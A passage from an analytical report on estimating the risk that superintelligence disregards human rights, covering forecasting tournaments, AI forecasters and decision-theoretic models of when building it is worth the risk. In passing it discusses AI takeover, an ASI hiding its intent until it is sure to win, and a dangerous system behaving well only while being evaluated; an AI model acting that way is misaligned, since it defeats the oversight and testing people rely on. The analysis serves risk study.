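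The method can go wrong if a forecaster knows something the others don't, since she then has a reason to leave that information out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

A larger team doesn't help when everybody shares the same mistaken assumption. On the olympiad question, reciprocal scoring would have given full marks to a superforecaster who correctly guessed that the others would say 2.3%, even though 2.3% was a bad forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction, because there is so little evidence to find. Now that the tournament's medians are public, forecasters in a future round could start from those and adjust them slightly.

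The experiment showed that people make an honest effort when they are scored against one another, at least on questions with evidence to study, but it could not show that careful forecasters are right about superintelligence. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the method's benefits might be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead, though they think even such limited benefits could save a great many lives.

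### Early indicators

Researchers at the institute have also searched more widely for cruxes like those in the adversarial collaboration. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which events would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The questions form a tree because some of them assume that an earlier event has happened.

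A useful indicator has to be both informative and reasonably likely. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10%. One event has a 20% chance of happening, and her figure would rise to 30% if it happened and fall to 5% if it didn't. Finding out whether it happens would move her figure by an average of 8 percentage points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). Another event would raise her figure to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Finding out whether that one happens would move her figure by an average of only 1.6 points, even though the event would be far more alarming.

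The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged how much the answers would change their minds, and compared some of the questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored only 6.3% on a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be, while the best popular question scored 0.28%.

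The second most informative question is almost a direct test of human rights. It asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do at least one of the following:

- freeze assets affecting 1% of the population, or 0.5% of GDP, for more than a year
- stop 5% of adults from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
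- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to some housing or jobs for a year

People could observe all of these, and a yes would be strong evidence that AI can violate rights on a large scale without killing anyone. How much it applied to an ASI would depend on who decided to violate those rights. If an AI carried out a cruel government's orders, that would be evidence about the government, and much weaker evidence about what an AI would choose for itself.

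McCaslin and colleagues plan to check from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. This will test whether they are consistent, but not whether they changed their minds by the right amount, since two people can react to the same event as they promised and still disagree about what it means. The group of forecasters was also small and included only worried experts and fairly sceptical superforecasters.

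### AI forecasters and smaller harms

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which four leading AI models estimate the risks every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short justification. The published figure is the median of the four models' estimates.

At the launch, the models' forecasts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Under the assumption of faster AI progress than each model had forecast, the 2030 figures rose by a typical factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

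AIRO also covers smaller harms from AI incidents, including cyberattacks and misaligned systems. An incident can count based on deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, with 100,000 deaths treated as equal to $220 billion. Harford sees an advantage in including smaller harms, because people can observe them and may learn something about larger risks. If the models give a 10% chance to each of many such losses, researchers can eventually check whether about one in ten happens.

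Extrapolating from small harms to large ones is less reliable for AI than for asteroids, where the same physics governs both. Most small AI harms might come from criminals and careless companies, while a takeover would come from a system with its own goals. An ASI that waited until it was sure to win might cause no smaller incidents first. AIRO's separate forecast of AI-enabled disempowerment bears more directly on rights, but is no easier to check in advance than a forecast of mass deaths.

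Nobody yet knows how far to trust AI forecasters on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions, and an AI won the Metaculus Cup in September. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus' best human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May. Alexander adds that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as people have, and that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The question of how likely a superintelligence would be to disregard human rights is conditional, because it assumes that somebody builds one.

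Researchers at the institute are studying that weakness with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision, play it through many times, count how often each result follows and compare the count with an AI's forecast. This should show whether an AI can work out the effects of a decision, at least in a world with fixed and known rules.

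## The probability at which building superintelligence stops being worth it

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not be enough to decide whether to build an ASI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may find that intolerable or well worth accepting, depending on how good they think life would be if things went well. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the highest risk worth taking, and their answers range from well under 1% to 97%.

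### The break-even calculation

Give the world without ASI a value of 1, a catastrophe a value of 0, and a successful ASI a value of G. If p is the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds the ASI, then building it has an expected value of (1 − p) × G. This is greater than 1 as long as p is below the break-even probability,

1 − 1/G

The break-even is 10% if success would make the world 11% better (G = 1.11), and 90% if it would make the world ten times as good (G = 10). So two people who agree that the risk is 30% can disagree about going ahead because one sets G at 1.2 (a break-even of 17%) and the other sets it at 3 (67%).

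The threshold is therefore as disputed as the risk, and nobody has measured G either. People can test their own G by asking what chance of death they would accept in exchange for life after ASI. Someone who says that life would be ten times better should accept an 89% chance of death to get it. Most people who say this would probably refuse, which would mean their G is lower than they claim.

A value of 0 suits extinction, but disregard of human rights also covers outcomes that are better or worse than extinction. For a catastrophe with value C, the break-even probability is (G − 1) ÷ (G − C). With G at 2, this is 50% for extinction, 67% for a comfortable life with no say in government (valued at 0.5), and 33% for permanent servitude (valued at −1). The formula assumes that benefits can make up for violated rights, which many people deny.

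### What a delay is worth

Governments and companies can also build an ASI later. Suppose that waiting would cut the risk from p₀ to p₁ but lose a fraction d of the benefit. Waiting is better when (1 − d) × (1 − p₁) × G is greater than (1 − p₀) × G, which means when

d < (p₀ − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₁)

Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% justifies losing about 5% of the benefit, while cutting it from 90% to 85% justifies losing 33%, because the second cut raises the chance of success by half, from 10% to 15%. The formula no longer contains G, so people who disagree about how good success would be can still agree about whether to wait. They should also check that building is worthwhile at either date. With a G of 5, the break-even risk is 80%, so building isn't worthwhile at 90% or 85%.

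The share of the benefit lost by delaying a year, d, depends mostly on whose lives count. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, 0.8% of the world's population. If an ASI would have saved them and only people now living count, a year's delay loses about 0.8% of the benefit. At a risk of 10%, waiting a year is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If future generations count equally and humanity could flourish for a million years, a year's delay loses only a millionth of the benefit, and cutting the risk by 0.0001 percentage points would justify the wait.

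### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied a gradual version of the choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner who wants to maximise human well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends above all on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

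Economists measure this with a number usually written θ (theta). If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can approach a ceiling but never pass it.

In the simplest version of the problem, the planner cares only about where humanity ends up. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

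growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption at the current level. Suppose that AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. The planner should then stop when a year of life is worth ten. With θ at 1, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With θ at 2, it happens after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the planner would never start.

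Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives as well as making people richer, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. A very rich person who would gain little from another car would still gain a great deal from another decade of health.

In 2025 Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk. A rough answer comes from what people already pay for safety. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, about what American regulators assume, then cutting everyone's risk of dying by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spending 1% of that output, or about $900 per person, would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.009 percentage points. This counts only people now living. It is hard to know whether the money would achieve even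 that, because nobody knows how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set much stricter limits. The two economists consider transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They split the risk into four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives
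- p₂, that it takes over the important decisions if it arrives
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it takes over
- p₄, that an AI with good goals at first can't be corrected when those goals turn out to be flawed

Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Carlsmith's six premises describe a single route to disaster, and this formula adds a second, slower one. If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

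For human rights, the most important number may be the probability of an AI takeover, which the paper doesn't always count as doom. In its best scenario, called cornucopia, a benevolent AI has taken over permanently and people can't overrule it. According to the paper, the economy can grow explosively only if slow human decisions no longer hold it back. Under this report's definitions, that scenario is permanent disempowerment, however rich people become. With all four of the paper's probabilities set at 50%, the chance of a takeover is 25%, so disempowerment is more likely than doom. One of its illustrative scenarios has a p(doom) of 15% and an 80% chance of takeover, and another has a p(doom) of 20% and a 30% chance of takeover.

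Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept in exchange for cornucopia. In their main example, the economy grows by 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one, and the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year. The table's middle column gives their break-even probabilities.

| θ | Break-even in the paper | Recalculated with a $1,000 minimum |
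|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

They think 1.5 is realistic and give 0.28% as their main result. (One passage of the paper has 0.0028%, which must be a mistake.) If the limit is 0.28%, even the median LEAP expert's estimate of a 10% chance of mass deaths by 2100 under rapid progress would be about 36 times too high for building superintelligence to be worth it.

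But the 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption. The paper measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and treats life at that minimum as no better than death. Its results fit a present level of about 47,000 times the minimum, which looks like a person's yearly consumption in dollars with a minimum of one dollar. With θ at 1.5, well-being at c times the minimum is

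2 × (1 − 1/√c)

which can never exceed 2. At 47,000 times the minimum, people already have 99.5% of the greatest well-being possible, so even unlimited wealth could hardly improve their lives, and G is barely above 1. With a more plausible minimum of $1,000 a year, they have about 85% of it. The break-even then rises from 0.28% to about 9%, as the last column shows. The conclusion that risk-averse people should accept far less risk survives this change, but the 0.28% does not.

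When θ is 1.5, discounting matters less for immediate extinction. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% moves the break-even only from 0.22% to 0.28%. Discounting matters far more for later extinction. In the main example, the planner would accept the certain death of all humanity if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at 3% a year everything after that date carries only about 0.28% of the total weight. At 1% a year, the threshold is 613 years. Anyone who thinks that people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive today should reject the 3% rate, at least for this purpose.

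Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption a planner should give up to remove the risk if nobody can stop the development of AI. With θ at 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This sacrifice is smaller than it seems, because an economy growing by 30% a year becomes eight times larger in about seven years. People who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would always be about seven years behind where they could have been.

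They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The 87.5% figure is what a guarantee of safety would be worth paying for, and nobody can provide one. But in the same model, cutting the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point is worth about 2% of consumption a year, so the case for spending more does not depend on a guarantee.

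The planner is also imaginary. As the paper acknowledges, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the real decision, and they seem much more comfortable with existential risk than most people. Someone with a θ of 1 would accept a 45% risk on everyone's behalf.

### Longer lives for people now living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches the highest limits by measuring the benefit in years of life. He compares building an ASI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some medical revolution. People have about 40 years left on average. If an ASI could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year, and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. G is then 1,400 ÷ 40, or 35, and the break-even is 97%.

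A smaller medical benefit makes the break-even probability much lower. If people gained only 20 years of life, G would be 60 ÷ 40 and the break-even probability would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Discounting also has a large effect. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and ρ the discount rate. The break-even is then

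1 − (m₁ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ)

With a discount rate of 3%, the break-even probability falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the extra 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. By the same formula, a younger person who expects to live another 60 years should accept a risk of up to 34%, and an older person who expects another six years, up to 84%. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off in policy shortens the best delay.

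Bostrom uses a much lower curvature than Growiec and Prettner, 0.26 compared with 1.5, and applies it to years of healthy life, not consumption. In his simple comparison without discounting, this curvature would make a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much, and would lower the break-even probability only to 93%. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30%.

Most of his paper is about when to launch. The table gives the best delay if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, for example from 20% to 18%. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

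| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after ASI twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

The first row comes from a simple rule. If r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (10.5% a year, compounded continuously, in this table), people should launch as soon as the risk falls to

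(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

This threshold is about 19%, whatever the risk was at the start. It falls to 3% if safety work halves the risk every year, and rises to 69% if safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year. Under the rule, people should accept more danger the worse they are at making ASI safe, because they gain less by waiting.

The rule probably overstates people's impatience. It assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1/40, so 2.5% of people now living would die in the first year of waiting, about three times the real share of 0.8%. Most people alive today are young enough to wait a while. Putting 0.8% into the same formula lowers the launch risk from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the delay from eight months to about eleven years. The exact delay would be shorter, because death rates rise as today's population ages, but it would still last years.

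In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after an ASI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore often recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on people being able to study a confined superintelligence safely, which MIRI would dispute.

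Counting future generations would change the answer more than any of these adjustments. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives or more. On that valuation, a year's delay would be worth its 62 million deaths even if it cut the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish people should be willing to accept a higher one.

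### Whether the model can guide policy

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now living, and counts little about them except their own well-being. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, or care about their grandchildren's world in ways that a count of healthy years leaves out. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would reject the whole idea of risking being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000, even if the risk were 1%. That is a guess, though a survey could test it.

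Häggström's strongest objection is that the paper does not mention consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a few people could decide to build superintelligence on behalf of eight billion. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. His criticism of the surgery comparison seems right, particularly since the highest risk worth accepting can differ so much between a young person and an old one.

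He also says that the thought of policymakers using the paper gives him nightmares, and he worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Amodei's company, Anthropic, has already summarised the paper's argument in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*).

Häggström notes that launching immediately is sometimes the best option in the model even at a 95% risk. This happens when safety work achieves nothing and future years count as much as present ones. If future years are instead discounted at 3%, the best option is never to launch. Which of these answers a policymaker took from the tables would depend mostly on the discount rate they chose.

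Bostrom advises readers at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers, and he writes at the end that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it overall. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that governments already care much more about living citizens than about people in the far future. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That reply is convincing, because someone who gave future generations even a small weight would accept much less risk than is acceptable in Bostrom's model.

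The calculation does not include human rights. Bostrom's p is the chance that AI kills everyone, or more generally the share of people it kills. Suppose an ASI were certain to take over and kill half of humanity, while the other half lived for 1,400 years under its rule. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 700, so building the ASI would be worth it under the simple model. One commenter raised the possibility that powerful people could use an obedient ASI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Years lived in servitude would also count in favour of building the ASI, unless the model gave them a negative value.

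Commenters also asked why the paper says so little about ordinary research on ageing. If medicine without ASI could raise remaining life expectancy to 400 years, G would fall from 35 to 3.5 and the limit from 97% to 71%. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but said it has been slow so far.

His list of ways a pause could backfire includes a threat to rights, since enforcing a worldwide ban might require so much surveillance and control that the world became more totalitarian. A government that wanted to protect human rights would have to compare that danger with the danger from an ASI, and could not assign the world without ASI a fixed value of 1.

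## Choosing a policy when the probability itself is uncertain

A break-even model compares a threshold with a probability, but experts' estimates of that probability range from under 1% to over 99%. A government must still choose a policy, and economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so without a trustworthy estimate. These rules sometimes lead to different policies.

Suppose a government can let companies build an ASI now, let them build it only after costly safeguards, or prevent them from building it. The table gives invented values for how well people would fare.

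| Policy | If the ASI would respect rights | If the ASI would disregard rights |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Build after safeguards | 90 | 45 |
| Don't build | 50 | 50 |

Safeguards lower the value of the outcome by 10 points if the ASI would have respected rights anyway, and raise it by 45 if it wouldn't have. If p is the probability that it would disregard rights, the expected value is 100 − 100p for building now, 90 − 45p for building after safeguards, and 50 for not building. Building now is best when p is below about 18%, building after safeguards is best from there to about 89%, and not building is best above that. So people who estimate p at 20% and 85% should support the same policy, while people who estimate it at 15% and 20% should support different ones.

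A policymaker can reject some options without estimating any probability. For example, a plan with a value of 40 whatever the ASI was like would be worse, in both columns of the table, than not building one. Decision theorists call such an option dominated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), reports near-consensus that people should discard dominated options. None of the three policies in the table is dominated. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable rules for choosing among such options, but no single best one.

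### Rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose the government's best information is a range from 10% to 90%, like Leike's. The next table gives each policy's expected value at three points in that range. The last column gives each policy's largest regret, which is the most its expected value falls short of the best policy's at any probability in the range.

| Policy | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Largest regret |
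|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Build after safeguards | 85.5 | 67.5 | 49.5 | 4.5 |
| Don't build | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

One rule is to use the midpoint, 50%, and pick the policy with the highest expected value, which is safeguards. The main objection is that the midpoint is arbitrary. For a range of 1% to 90%, for example, the ordinary midpoint is 45.5%, which favours safeguards, but the geometric midpoint (the square root of 0.01 × 0.90) is 9.5%, which favours building now. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same objection to the principle of indifference in *‘We simply do not know’*.

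A more cautious rule is to judge each policy by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities, and pick the policy whose lowest value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out the conditions under which a person's choices follow this rule. They began with Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. People typically prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because someone who thought red had less than an even chance in the unknown urn should prefer that urn when betting on black. The choice makes sense if people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them.

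In the table, this rule (a form of maximin) favours not building, because 50 is slightly more than 49.5. To gain half a point at 90%, the government gives up 35.5 points at 10%. Puppe and Schlag (2006) call this focus on the worst case, however bad it is, a central objection to maximin. The result is also fragile, because the rule would favour safeguards if the top of the range were 88%, and Leike did not choose the ends of his range that carefully.

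The statistician Leonard Savage also objected that someone following maximin might ignore even extensive information, as Sadler (2015) discusses in *Minimax and the value of information*. Under maximin, a government that started with a probability range of 0% to 100% would never build a superintelligence, whatever it learned, because evidence can't narrow that range.

Savage suggested minimising the largest regret instead. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski recommends this rule when the evidence fits several theories and nobody can credibly say how likely each one is. In the table, the rule selects safeguards, whose largest regret is 4.5, compared with 40 for either of the other policies. Unlike maximin, the rule counts the benefits people miss as well as the harms they suffer.

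But an option that nobody should choose can change which policy has the smallest regret. Suppose somebody adds a crash programme that has a value of 150 if the ASI respects rights and −50 if it doesn't, perhaps because its failures are worse than ordinary ones. At a 10% probability of disregard, the programme is worth 130, so the largest regret for safeguards rises to 44.5, while that for building now stays at 40. The rule then selects building now, even though it rejects the crash programme, whose largest regret is 80. A lobbyist could therefore change which policy the rule selects by proposing a reckless option.

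Manski also points out that a planner who can divide a population between two treatments may regret less by using both. Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 80% of patients and treatment B between 50% and 60%. Giving everyone A could fall up to 20 points short of the best choice, and giving everyone B up to 30. Giving 40% of patients B and the rest A limits the shortfall to 12 points. Governments can split a research budget between approaches to safety in this way, but they can't split the release of an ASI, because they can't expect it to affect only the part of the world that receives it.

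### When to plan for the worst

A Lawfare article on regulation calls AI a prime example of a technology that justifies maximin. It argues that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, regulating is better than waiting until someone can calculate the costs and benefits.

Sunstein examines when it is sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, using three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which one option pays $100 or gets you shot, the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist, and you know nothing about the odds. Almost anyone would take the second option.

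An ASI fits Rawls's first and last conditions well, but people disagree about whether it fits the second, that the possible gains matter little. They matter little to someone who thinks more wealth would barely improve rich people's lives, as in Growiec and Prettner's main example, but a great deal to someone who hopes to live for 1,400 years. Sunstein adds that maximin is trivial advice if following it costs almost nothing, and that if it costs a lot, a society that spent heavily on every possible catastrophe might have nothing left for likelier harms. He notes that earlier writers chose nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for maximin, and that both examples now look badly out of date. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

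The philosopher Huw Price makes a simpler case for precaution, which he first developed with Matthew Connolly. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the first table, for example, if building now had a value of −1,000 instead of 0 when the ASI disregards rights, it would be the best policy only if the probability of disregard were below about 1%, rather than 18%. With a value of −1,000,000, the limit would be about one in 100,000.

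Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either, but their rough judgement was much closer to the actual rate than the official figure was.

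Taken to its limit, Price's principle leads to a problem called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow, by magic, with more happiness than has ever existed. However improbable you think this is, he can promise enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Likewise, anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could use the principle to forbid almost anything. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. That is a fair answer at 10% or even 1%, but it means that precaution needs at least a rough probability to distinguish serious warnings from far-fetched ones.

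Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once extinction is a possible outcome, people will accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it, although an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. The article praises the physicists who studied whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Price would presumably approve too, because they took an unlikely disaster seriously enough to study it before the test, but nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for ASI.

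Precautions can also be dangerous. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that because every option carries risks, a universal rule of precaution forbids every step, including doing nothing. Preventing ASI might deprive people of new medicines that would have saved their lives, or require the kind of worldwide surveillance that Bostrom feared. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) goes further, arguing that regulators cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses of AI to general ones. Her approach suits mistakes that people can survive and correct, which is most mistakes with ordinary AI, but it would not help after a permanent loss of control.

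### Which decisions depend on the figure

A ban and a race to build require the most confidence about the probability. In the first table, expected value supports a race only below 18% and a ban only above 89%. Other payoffs would change these limits, but someone who wants either policy has to defend a probability estimate or explain why the gains or losses are so large that the estimate hardly matters.

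In a comment on an article by Hanania, a reader argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, aimed at cutting the risk by a few orders of magnitude. In the first table, the best policy is also the same at both probabilities, but it is to build now. If the catastrophe is valued at −1,000, the best policy at both is to use safeguards, as the reader wants. So the reader's claim depends on how bad extinction is compared with what people would lose by waiting.

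Testing an ASI before releasing it makes sense over a much wider range of probabilities. In decision theory, information is worth whatever it adds to the expected value of the choice that follows. Suppose a government puts the risk at 30%. Without a test, its best policy is safeguards, with an expected value of 76.5. With a perfect test, it could build now if the ASI would respect rights and not build otherwise, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, so the test is worth 8.5 points. The table also gives the value of a less reliable test, which correctly identifies 80% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones.

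| Probability of disregard | Best policy without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of an 80% reliable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Build now | 5 | 1.8 |
| 30% | Safeguards | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| 50% | Safeguards | 7.5 | 0 |
| 90% | Don't build | 5 | 2.3 |

A perfect test that lowered the score by one point would be worth running for anyone whose estimate was between 2% and 98%. The less reliable test wouldn't help someone whose estimate was 50%, because it would move their estimate to either 20% or 80%, and safeguards are the best policy at both. So a government that pays for evaluations should decide in advance what it would do differently after a bad result. An evaluation would also be useless if a dangerous system could recognise it and behave well until it was over.

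Waiting can be valuable for the same reason, because a government can still build an ASI later but may never be able to undo a takeover. Suppose that waiting ten years lowers the payoff by 5 points and reveals for certain whether an ASI would respect rights. Waiting is then worth 95 − 50p, which is better than all three original policies whenever p is between 10% and 90%. If waiting might not reveal the answer, then at p = 30% it is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the answer is at least about 59%.

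Waiting makes most sense if people use the time for research. Sunstein quotes American guidance that regulators should consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but that delay has costs too. He observes that the lack of data also makes those costs hard to calculate. Waiting may not be fully reversible if a less careful country builds a superintelligence in the meantime.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A requirement to report serious AI incidents probably qualifies, because the break-ins of 2026 harmed outside organisations, whatever they imply about superintelligence. Much safety research probably does too, because people also want ordinary AI systems to follow instructions. *p(Doom) Is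 Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article sceptical of the whole debate, similarly concludes that the necessary measures are usually more familiar and less sweeping than either side supposes.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in their advice. If an ASI were 90% likely to disregard human rights, incident reporting would help a little but would hardly be enough. A government that adopted only measures worthwhile at negligible risk would in effect be treating the risk as negligible.

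Low estimates can also be a misleading argument against regulation. Another of Hanania's readers points out that some forecasters may be optimistic partly because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If a government cites their optimism as a reason not to act, it removes one of the grounds for that optimism.

### Justifying restrictions and consenting to risk

Narayanan and Kapoor base their advice partly on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, under which some people and companies would lose much more than others. The government would have to explain to those who lose most why a speculative future danger justifies the sacrifice.

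However, letting a company build an ASI also depends on the controversial belief that the danger to everyone else is small enough to accept. Liberals have usually agreed that the state may stop one person from endangering another. The dispute is therefore about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it steps in, which this principle alone doesn't settle. Under the principle, though, small burdens on a few companies are easier to justify than large burdens on everyone.

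In his resignation statement, Coxon accused the leading companies of recklessly racing to build systems they cannot fully control or comprehend, according to the Los Angeles Times. His charge that they were gambling with people's lives would be serious even if the odds were good, because most of those people never agreed to the risk.

Some philosophers think that imposing a serious risk on people without their consent violates their rights, even if the expected benefit is large and nobody is harmed in the end. A surgeon who operated on a sleeping stranger would wrong him even if the operation was very likely to succeed and did cure him. On this view, none of the calculations above could justify building an ASI, because expected benefits are not a substitute for consent. Human rights also protect individuals against majorities, so a vote in favour might not justify imposing the risk on those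 who voted against.

The difficulty is that everyone constantly imposes risks on other people. A driver slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes without asking their permission. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson answers that people have a right not to be exposed to such risks, but that others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits everyone. Pedestrians put up with traffic because they also benefit from cars and deliveries, and because the law limits speed and makes drivers carry insurance.

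Building an ASI would not fit that description well today. A few companies would impose the risk on everyone, no insurer could compensate the victims of a takeover, and no law guarantees people a share of the gains. Governments could change some of this. But defenders of the rights view can't ignore probability altogether, because then a one-in-a-billion risk would be as objectionable as a one-in-ten risk. They need to say how small a risk must be before it can be imposed on people without asking them.

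The rights view also has to deal with people who would consent to the risk. Someone with an incurable disease might gladly accept a 20% risk from an ASI that could cure it. Stopping them doesn't impose a new danger on them, but it may remove their only hope. Most defenders of the rights view would reply that nobody may endanger other people to save themselves. That is usually right, but it is harder to accept when hundreds of millions of people hope to be saved.

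### Risk limits in other industries

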